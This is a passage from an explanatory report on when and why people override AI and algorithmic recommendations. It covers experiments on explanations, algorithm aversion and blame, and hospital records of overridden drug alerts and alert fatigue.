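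Giving weight to the sources was reasonable. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But a source can support a wrong answer, perhaps because it is about a different kind of patient. For example, a guideline that recommends a drug for a particular rash may not be a good reason to give it to someone who is pregnant. Physicians who check only whether the guideline recommends the drug will miss this problem.

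Chanda and colleagues did not include a group that saw the AI's answers without sources, so they can't say how much of the improvement or the harm came from the sources. A physician who already found an answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously.

### Explanations that lead people to override

Explanations can also increase overriding if they reveal something people object to. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations highlighted relevant words, such as "research", and others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she". People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when gendered words were highlighted, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

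People were right to object to gender as a reason, but a prediction based partly on gender can still be correct. If the AI predicts that a woman is a teacher partly because of the word "she", she may still be a teacher. Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) also judged explanations by what they already believed. In a loan example, many preferred explanations that cited income or employment, and some considered all demographic facts irrelevant to the AI's decision. Users can therefore trust a bad recommendation because its explanation matches their expectations, or doubt a good one because its explanation doesn't.

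Sometimes people override a recommendation because they think it is unfair, even if they believe it is accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. Participants considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated low risk and the other high risk. They could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally. The plan registered in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* was to include 2,500 people.

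Explanations ranged from a vague description of how the AI worked to SHAP charts that included the borrowers' race and gender. When an explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally, a relative increase of 40.6% (from about 18% to about 26%). Changes in how accurate people thought the AI was did not explain this increase. Whether these overrides were justified depends on whether the aim was to maximise the lender's profit or to treat the borrowers fairly, which measures of predictive accuracy cannot settle.

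### Wanting explanations and not looking at them

Chan also let many participants choose whether to see an explanation. About 80% opted to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Half of the participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and the other half received a dollar if the loan was repaid. The second group was more eager to see the scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

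When Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether a phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared, so participants don't seem to have been avoiding extra reading. Those paid for repayment apparently preferred not to learn that they might be profiting from discrimination. Other participants, who could reduce a loan officer's bonus at a small cost to themselves, imposed 51% higher penalties on officers who had chosen not to find out.

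In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and still found that people undervalued explanations. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants could buy an explanation of whether the gap was the reason. They then learnt for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

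Knowing about the certificate should have made the explanation more valuable, because people who knew could discount the label if the gap had produced it, but not if something else had. People who didn't know had little reason to depart from the AI's assessment, whichever explanation they received. Yet the amount that people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they learnt about the certificate. It rose by 23.7% when Chan explained this reasoning to them. People who have context the AI lacks may therefore fail to ask for the explanation that would help them use it, just as people who double count evidence may not think to ask for a list of inputs.

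People value explanations in other settings. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of 33 physicians surveyed agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants in an investment game paid an average of 1.005 coins for unexplained AI advice and 1.774 coins for the alternatives. But half of Wagner and Schlippe's participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested, so wanting explanations didn't make the physicians good at judging them.

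These results are compatible because people can want an explanation without reading it, and read it without checking the recommendation against it. Saying in a survey that explanations matter takes little effort. Reading one takes time and can bring unwelcome news, as it did for the loan officers. Checking takes more effort still and often requires knowledge the reader lacks, so many people will judge the recommendation by how convincing the explanation sounds. People who say they overrode a system because it gave no reasons may therefore be right that reasons would have changed their decision, but the new decision might not have been better.

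### Whether the reasons are real

A SHAP chart is an approximation, but it is based on how a model's output responds to its inputs. A language model's written reasons are less closely tied to its recommendation. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produced both the recommendation and the reasons by generating likely text, so the reasons are plausible but may not describe how it reached the recommendation. The same is true of the reasons the shoppers gave for choosing among identical stockings.

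Fok and Weld think that how an AI reached its answer is largely irrelevant to an individual decision, and for a maze they are right. If the path the AI marked leads to the exit, it makes no difference how the AI found it. The same applies to a written argument if the reader can check every fact and step in it.

Whether an explanation gives the real reason for a recommendation matters more when people can't verify the recommendation. Suppose a lender's AI marks down a borrower because of race, and a language model explains the rating by citing the borrower's low income. The borrower may have a low income and the argument may be reasonable, but the loan officer would never learn that race had lowered the rating. Chan's participants could object to the use of race only because their chart showed it.

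The borrower with the certificate is another example. If an explanation wrongly attributes the high-risk label to the employment gap, a loan officer who knows about the certificate will discount the label, even though the AI based it on something else, such as missed payments. The officer would be using a true private fact sensibly, but would reject a sound warning because the explanation was false.

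## Experiments on visible errors, control and blame

People readily cite missing context and weak explanation as reasons for overriding a system. Experiments have found other causes that people may not mention or even notice. The best known is seeing the system make a mistake.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how past students had ranked in their class, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same facts, so the design rules out missing context as a reason for overriding the model.

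Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students. Others made predictions themselves and saw their own results, and the rest saw both sets of results or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Seeing their own mistakes didn't make them significantly less likely to choose their own predictions. People who had seen the model's results were also less likely to choose it over a stranger's predictions, so pride in their own work can't be the whole explanation.

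In another of the studies, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their guesses about the typical size of the errors show what they learnt from watching:

| Average error, in ranks | Actual | Guess by people who had seen no results | Guess by people who had seen both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Participant | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Ten rounds of feedback made people's estimates of the model's performance less accurate, while their estimates of their own performance stayed about right. On average, they still thought the model performed better than they did. But among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen its results and 55% chose it if they had.

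Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked only 6 correctly. The mistake was to count this against the model when the alternative was worse. In another study, described by Chicago Booth, people learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They then used their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

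Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that make mistakes because they assume algorithms can't learn from them. Dietvorst's participants also thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes, but they showed little sign of learning. In one study, their average error was 29.1 percentiles during the practice round and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's was 22.6 both times.

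Participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, so rejecting it was more like abandoning a tool than overriding a single recommendation. The effect may be weaker when people can gradually adjust how much they rely on the model. A later forecasting experiment measured how much weight people gave to advice and did not find the expected rise in algorithm aversion immediately after a bad forecast. After a single error, people's use of the algorithm's advice grew faster than their use of human advice. In the original research, the effect was not statistically clear in one of the four studies that tested it when the analysis included only people who had seen the model outperform the human.

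### Gambling on a perfect answer

People may also reject a forecast because they care more about being exactly right than about being close. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) call this *diminishing sensitivity to error*. An error of two feels much worse than no error, but an error of 12 feels hardly worse than an error of 10.

Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4, while a manager's are perfect half the time and off by 9 the other half. The manager's average error is 4.5, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. But if the manager's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm's forecasts always cause a displeasure of √4 = 2, while the manager's own cause an average of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, so the manager will prefer to forecast alone.

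This preference matters most when outcomes are hard to predict. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which Dietvorst and Bharti varied the uncertainty of a task and let participants choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, the algorithm became less likely to give a perfect answer, and more participants chose their own predictions. Some recognised that the algorithm was better on average but still chose their own predictions because they thought these were more likely to be perfect. That belief can't explain the airline results, where people thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, so the two experiments seem to have found different causes.

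The gamble makes sense in a competition that only the closest guess can win, but not for a shop that loses money on every unsold coat. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, found across 16 studies that people often predict the most likely outcome, whereas many statistical models predict the average. In his example, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 and a most common result of 5. Someone who changes a forecast of 3.2 to 5 may understand the model perfectly well and have no extra information. They want the most likely result instead of the average, and neither more data nor an explanation would give them that.

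### Advice from algorithms and advice from people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which suggests that people don't simply dislike algorithms. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then told some that other people had estimated it at 163 pounds and the rest that an algorithm had. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged other people's guesses. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

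The result was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to favour human advice.

These findings are compatible with Dietvorst's, since Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. But people can prefer an algorithm to another person and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, participants moved 34% of the way towards an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses and 24% of the way towards one person's guess. To be most accurate, they should have moved almost all the way towards the average and about halfway towards the single guess.

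Logg and colleagues also used the airline task to separate distrust of algorithms from attachment to one's own judgement. Without seeing any results, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Their confidence in the model was about the same in both cases, but they were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's. A wish for control may also contribute, since people in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

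Professionals can be less willing than lay people to take advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 lay people on four tasks, including geopolitical forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms, so their response to the algorithm does not show that they distrusted algorithms in particular. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay people.

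However, experts don't always resist a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the experts worse at correcting it, and their revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating than under the human label.

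### Blame and regret

People may also consider how a decision will look if it goes wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to go against an AI evaluation that a student might be suicidal, because of potential liability. McLaughlin and Spiess model this fear as an extra penalty for mistakes made when going against a recommendation. Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public imposes that penalty.

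In one experiment, 2,765 US adults read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison, which came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

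The results did not support the therapist's fear that overriding an algorithm brings more blame than following it. Compared with blame for a judge who decided alone, blame rose by about 6% of the scale when the judge overrode the algorithm and 9% when the judge followed it, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. In a follow-up with 1,423 people, neither increase was significant, so even these small effects did not replicate clearly.

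When the judge overrode the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. A doctor whose decisions are open to review by other doctors might therefore face more blame for overriding an algorithm than an elected judge would. The experiment covered only the mistake of releasing someone dangerous, not that of needlessly imprisoning someone harmless.

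Ozer and colleagues measured the blame that observers assign, but the blame that decision-makers expect is what affects overrides. A separate experiment came closer to measuring expected blame by asking participants about regret in hypothetical scenarios. Participants reported more regret after choosing AI than after choosing a human, and the gap was smaller when the researchers described AI use as the norm. They also blamed technology less than they blamed people, which increased their regret when they had chosen AI over a human expert. Fear of regret could therefore make people override a recommendation, while fear of a lawsuit makes them follow it. Few people would report either fear in a survey as a fault in the system.

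### When people prefer AI and when they avoid it

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't need to be personal. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50.

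A version of the analysis in the supplement to the meta-analysis, which leaves out eight outliers, shows that one condition isn't enough. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI:

| | Low need for personal treatment | High need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as highly capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Logg's result on romantic attraction fits this pattern less well, since attraction is highly personal. Results also vary a lot within each group. Even for the top-left cell, the analysis implies that 80% of new studies would have results between −0.14 and 0.67.

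The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues includes no articles published after 2022, so it mostly reflects attitudes from before chatbots became common. In another meta-analysis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. This preference was smaller in recent years and in more realistic experiments. Both meta-analyses cover attitudes as well as behaviour, and Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour.

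### What "it lacked context" can mean

In four of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants compared the model with the human forecaster on several abilities. In the student task, they rated the human as better at "detecting exceptions", although the model had the same facts and made better predictions. In the airline task, they saw no difference. People may think of students, but not states, as individuals whom a formula can misjudge. If asked why they rejected the model, some participants might have sincerely said that it couldn't take a student's circumstances into account. But missing facts can't explain why those who had seen the model's results rejected it more often, because all the groups had the same facts as the model.

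When people say in a survey that a system lacked context, they may be giving the true cause of an override or a reason that they found afterwards. It can also be both, if a nurse has a relevant fact but would have accepted the recommendation had the system not been wrong the day before. Giving the system the fact in only some cases would help to separate these, as it would for patients who object to medical AI. Researchers could also vary whether users have seen the system make a mistake. In an invented experiment, four groups of users receive the same recommendations and know whether the system has the fact. They override at these rates:

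| | System lacks the fact | System has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| User has seen no mistake | 30% | 10% |
| User has seen a mistake | 45% | 25% |

The missing fact adds 20 percentage points to the override rate, and seeing a mistake adds 15. If users in the bottom-right group say that the system lacked this fact, their reason can't be right. Users in the bottom-left group could truthfully give the same reason, but it would leave out the mistake, which accounts for a third of their overrides. The SAS survey varied neither condition, so it can't show how many of the respondents who cited inadequate context would have accepted the recommendation if the system had used the missing facts.

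## Hospital records of overridden drug alerts

The longest-studied record of people overriding automated recommendations comes from hospitals. Since at least 2000, researchers have examined how doctors respond when software warns them about a drug they are ordering. Many hospitals ask doctors for their reasons at the time, so the records include both the decision and the stated reason. Doctors override most of these alerts, often rightly, but the reasons they record do not reliably show why they did so.

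### How a drug alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against a set of rules, which hospitals often buy from a specialist company. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, needs an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The software finds warfarin on the patient's medication list, matches the two drugs to a rule and warns the doctor that they interact. Other rules cover allergies, doses, duplicate prescriptions and drugs that are risky in pregnancy or for people with weak kidneys.

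Systems differ in which patient data they check. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes one in a Seoul emergency department that checked age, sex, allergies, diseases and pregnancy but not laboratory results. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes basic allergy systems, which check only the patient's allergy list, from more complex ones that also check whether the patient has taken the drug safely before.

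Allergy rules usually cover related drugs too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The doctor had ordered the exact drug on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of them. The rest were for related drugs, such as codeine for someone with a recorded allergy to morphine.

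Hospitals also differ in how doctors override an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes two hospitals in Riyadh where the doctor could cancel the order, change it or override the alert. To override it, the doctor had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation. In Seoul, the warning appeared beside the order and the doctor could continue without responding. That system collected no reasons, and Yoo and colleagues had to infer overrides from the orders. For example, they counted an override if an alert warned against combining two drugs and the doctor ordered both.

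### Why the override rate misleads

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Many large counts found rates near the top of that range. Two examples are *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), at a hospital in Medina, and *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), at ten US healthcare organisations.

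| Setting | Type of alert | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul emergency department | All drug alerts | 102,887 | 63.8% |
| Ten US organisations | Interactions | 3.1 million | 91% |
| Medina hospital | Interactions | 7,098 | 92% |
| Two Riyadh hospitals | All drug alerts | 4.4 million | 95.2% |
| Birmingham hospital | Allergies | 101,492 | 98.9% |

The Seoul rate is probably too low, because the hospital's log omitted many overrides. If it omitted them as often as in the sample that Park and colleagues later checked, the true rate would be about 95%. However, that sample came from alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its supplier of rules by then.

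Even an accurate override rate shows very little about whether doctors respond well to alerts. Park's panel judged only 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. If the physicians had followed those 28 and overridden the rest, their override rate would have been 92.7%. Their actual rate was almost the same, at 92.9%, even though they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

A system can also generate huge numbers of alerts that nobody should follow. In Riyadh, almost 80% of alerts warned of duplicate drugs. A doctor who wanted to prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate-drug alerts. For hospital inpatients, the system produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

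### How reviewers judge an override

To judge whether overrides were appropriate, reviewers usually agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on published guidelines and clinical experience, then check each case against the patient's records. In Seoul, the three panel members looked at details such as age, weight and blood tests. They judged the cases independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

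The panel called an alert relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and helped the physician with the order, so an accurate alert could fail if it told the physician nothing new. The panel agreed only moderately about relevance (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Park and colleagues also left out interaction alerts, so the 7.3% doesn't cover one of the most studied types.

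Pharmacists in Riyadh used a much easier test for the alerts, counting one as appropriate if the software had followed its own rules in showing it. Of the 307 alerts they checked, 246 (80%) passed. They judged the overrides by the patient's circumstances and found 244 (79%) appropriate. In at least 183 of the 307 cases, therefore, both the alert and the doctor's override were appropriate. The two studies mostly agree about the doctors. Their figures for appropriate alerts, 80% and 7.3%, differ largely because the Riyadh test was whether the software had followed its rules, while the other study's test was whether the alert was useful.

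Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and it varied by type of alert. The results they list for individual studies include some lower figures:

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
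| Drug interaction | 0–84% |

These rates vary partly because the researchers selected different kinds of overrides. The 0% comes from a study of overrides in which doctors had given the warning's inaccuracy as their reason, so it doesn't mean that every override of an interaction alert was wrong. Reviewers in these studies agreed well (0.79 to 0.97), which shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right.

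Judgements about whether an override was appropriate bear some relation to harm. In one intensive care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Following the alerts would not necessarily have prevented all of these events, because the patients whose alerts were inappropriately overridden may have been more fragile. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that 158 of 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care were inappropriate. In 45 of them, the drug combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, and in 26 it could damage the heart.

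### Which reasons amount to missing context

Wright and colleagues sorted about two million recorded reasons for overriding interaction alerts into categories. The table compares the main categories with the reasons that Alanazi and colleagues found in Medina.

| Recorded reason | Ten US organisations | Medina | Is it missing context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | 33% | No, it is a plan for managing the risk |
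| Dose adjusted, or will adjust it | 5% | 27% | No, for the same reason |
| Patient already tolerates the drugs | 6% | 26% | Yes, if the system did not use that history |
| Benefit outweighs risk, or no good alternative | 18% | Under 1% | Only if it rests on a particular fact, such as the failure of other drugs |
| Alert inaccurate or not clinically significant | 20% | Not listed | Only if something about this patient makes the alert inapplicable |
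| Error in the patient's data | 0.1% | Not listed | Yes |

In the US data, missing context could therefore account for between 6% and 45% of the recorded reasons. A doctor who chooses "not clinically significant" may know something the rule left out, such as that this patient's heart rhythm is normal, or may disagree with the rule for all patients. The percentages also depend heavily on one organisation, which supplied two thirds of the reasons, and on the options in each menu. "Will monitor" was the most common type of reason even though only half of the organisations had it on their menus.

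Doctors may have followed the recommendation in some of the alerts they overrode. In Medina, they chose "will monitor as recommended" or "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 60% of overridden alerts. If they did what they said, the share of alerts they truly overrode was about 37% instead of 92%. But only one of the ten US organisations let doctors order any of the monitoring from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. At the other nine, doctors had to remember to place a separate order.

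The claim that a patient already tolerates a drug is easier to check. Masud and colleagues found that in 70% of the allergy alerts in Birmingham, the patient had already received the drug at the hospital. In 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The hospital had this information in its records, but the alert rules didn't use it.

Inaccurate allergy lists make the problem worse. A clinician in Khan and Schnipper's *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) said that staff had long ago listed itching from opioids, a common side effect, as an allergy, so the alert came up with every opioid order. In Birmingham, opioids caused more than half of the allergy alerts, and itching was the most common reaction listed in the alerts that doctors overrode. Corrections don't always last. Légat and colleagues describe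 a study of patients whose skin tests had shown no penicillin allergy. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their records without good reason.

Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the allergy alerts. The upper figure is harder to defend because it includes patients who received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove tolerance unless someone checked how the patient responded. Poly and colleagues mention a patient who developed a rash from the antibiotic vancomycin after a doctor overrode the alert on the grounds that the patient had taken it before without a reaction.

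Earlier use of the drug probably doesn't explain why doctors overrode these alerts either. If it did, they should have overridden a smaller share of alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug, but they overrode 98.8% of those alerts and 98.9% of the others.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes may make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but about 4% of the rest. With these alerts, the patient's history does seem to have influenced the decision. Some of the gap may reflect where patients were treated, since override rates ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

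### Careless and default entries

Doctors in Birmingham rarely recorded what the patient files showed. In 42.8% of entries, they chose an option saying they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. In another 29.1%, they reported only that they were reviewing the chart and taking no action, and in about 0.5%, they reported that the allergy information was wrong. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they get so many false alarms that they can often predict the next one, and that they pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

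Some of the recorded reasons can't be true explanations. Wright and colleagues found almost 85,000 overrides of drug interaction alerts with reasons that had nothing to do with interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Seven of the ten organisations offered at least one irrelevant option, often because they used the same menu for every type of alert, and one organisation's menu had 100 entries.

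In Riyadh, 43% of the entries were "physician approved override", which only restates that the doctor overrode the alert. Another 38% were "no overridden reason selected", so at most 19% gave any information about why. Doctors typed something in 13,461 cases, but 68% of it was nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Slight and colleagues found a similar reluctance to explain among doctors in their study, who chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases.

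Requiring doctors to give a reason for each override makes the record more complete but not more accurate. At the two US organisations that required a reason, every override had one. Where reasons were optional, doctors gave them for between 8% and 82% of overrides. Wright and colleagues say that hospitals collect reasons partly to document that the doctor knew about the risk, in case of harm or a malpractice claim. A doctor with that in mind might choose "will monitor" over "this alert is not useful", whatever the real reason was.

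Passing responsibility to someone else is another risk. Some doctors chose "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", but the system did not necessarily tell that person, so a pharmacist might never learn that the doctor was relying on them to check the order.

Some entries are still useful despite these problems. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), a study of alerts about blood pressure treatment for people with kidney disease, the most common reason for overriding was that the doctor planned to repeat the measurement. A doctor who doubts a reading has good reason to wait. Some typed comments also gave specific missing facts, such as that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

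### Alert fatigue

The alert fatigue that Park and colleagues suspected in Seoul could arise in at least two ways. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish *cognitive overload*, in which people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, from *desensitization*, in which people stop noticing an alert as it becomes familiar. Removing useless alerts should reduce overload, while changing an alert's appearance might help with desensitization.

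Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the rate had little room to fall further. The effect of receiving more alerts was clearer for reminders about care such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. At that rate, someone who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 10% after getting two more per visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient.

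This pattern fits overload. Acceptance of new reminders did not decline steadily, as desensitization would predict, but the researchers could test this on only six reminders. Clinicians who got more reminders may also have had sicker patients and less time for each task, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole difference.

A doctor who has learnt to expect false alarms may dismiss a real one. In Birmingham, doctors overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction, almost the same share as for milder reactions (98.9%). The Seoul physicians were more selective, overriding 96% of the irrelevant alerts and 54% of the relevant ones.

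Staff also ignore alerts for reasons other than fatigue. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. Another dismissed alerts that appeared on opening a patient's chart because they interrupted a more urgent task, but might have welcomed the same alerts an hour later.

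Hospitals keep adding alerts partly because the people who approve them worry more about missed warnings than about wasted time. A committee can be blamed for a missing alert if a patient is harmed, but nobody investigates the time clinicians lose to irrelevant alerts, a few seconds at a time. A committee member told Khan and Schnipper that decisions tend towards over-alerting, and an information systems specialist considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. Only 15 of the hundreds of clinicians invited took part in the study, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Some hospitals now filter alerts or rank them by severity to reduce the burden.

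### Machine-learning alerts

Most of the alerts described so far come from fixed rules. Recent results are mixed on whether machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past records, produce fewer irrelevant alerts. Doctors act on about half of the alerts from two such systems that rarely interrupt them, while hospital staff ignore most alerts from a widely used sepsis model.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested a system called MedGuard for a year in the outpatient clinics of a hospital in Taiwan. MedGuard looks for drugs that don't match any diagnosis on the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis that would explain them. It raised alerts for only 2.28% of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts.

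That acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for rule-based alerts, because accepting often meant adding a missing diagnosis, such as high blood pressure, and leaving the treatment unchanged. Doctors can agree to supply missing context much more easily than to give up a prescription. Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% over the year. Fatigue could explain the fall, but so could the departments the hospital was adding during that time, since acceptance ranged from 0% in rheumatology to 97% in ophthalmology. Some of the researchers worked for the company that developed MedGuard.

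Another system, MedAware, flags prescriptions that look unusual for the patient. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* cites an earlier trial in which it raised 282 alerts for 78,017 prescriptions, and doctors changed or stopped 135 of the prescriptions. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), Sheba Medical Center in Israel found that MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and that MedAware's alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

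If the last comparison is per alert, as seems likely, the new system led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total as the old one. Turning the old system off would mean fewer interruptions for doctors, but the hospital could lose useful warnings. The two systems also catch different problems. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing system would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

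The records company Epic's sepsis model has the same problem as the rule-based alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that an updated version still raised many false alarms at several hospitals. One clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed could not recall ever catching a new case of sepsis because of an alert.

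Many hospitals mute repeated sepsis alerts for a few hours to reduce alert fatigue, but this can hide important ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated muting at one health system and found that it lowered the model's score for telling apart patients who would and wouldn't develop sepsis to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early on, and the muting that followed silenced alerts closer to when they became ill.

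## Field data from courts, child welfare, retail and admissions

A judge's decision to keep somebody in jail before trial is harder to assess than a doctor's decision to override an alert, which hospital reviewers can check against the patient's chart. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether they would have turned up. Employers likewise never see how rejected applicants would have done the job, and a shop has no sales figures for a part it didn't stock. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes, or labels, they can observe.

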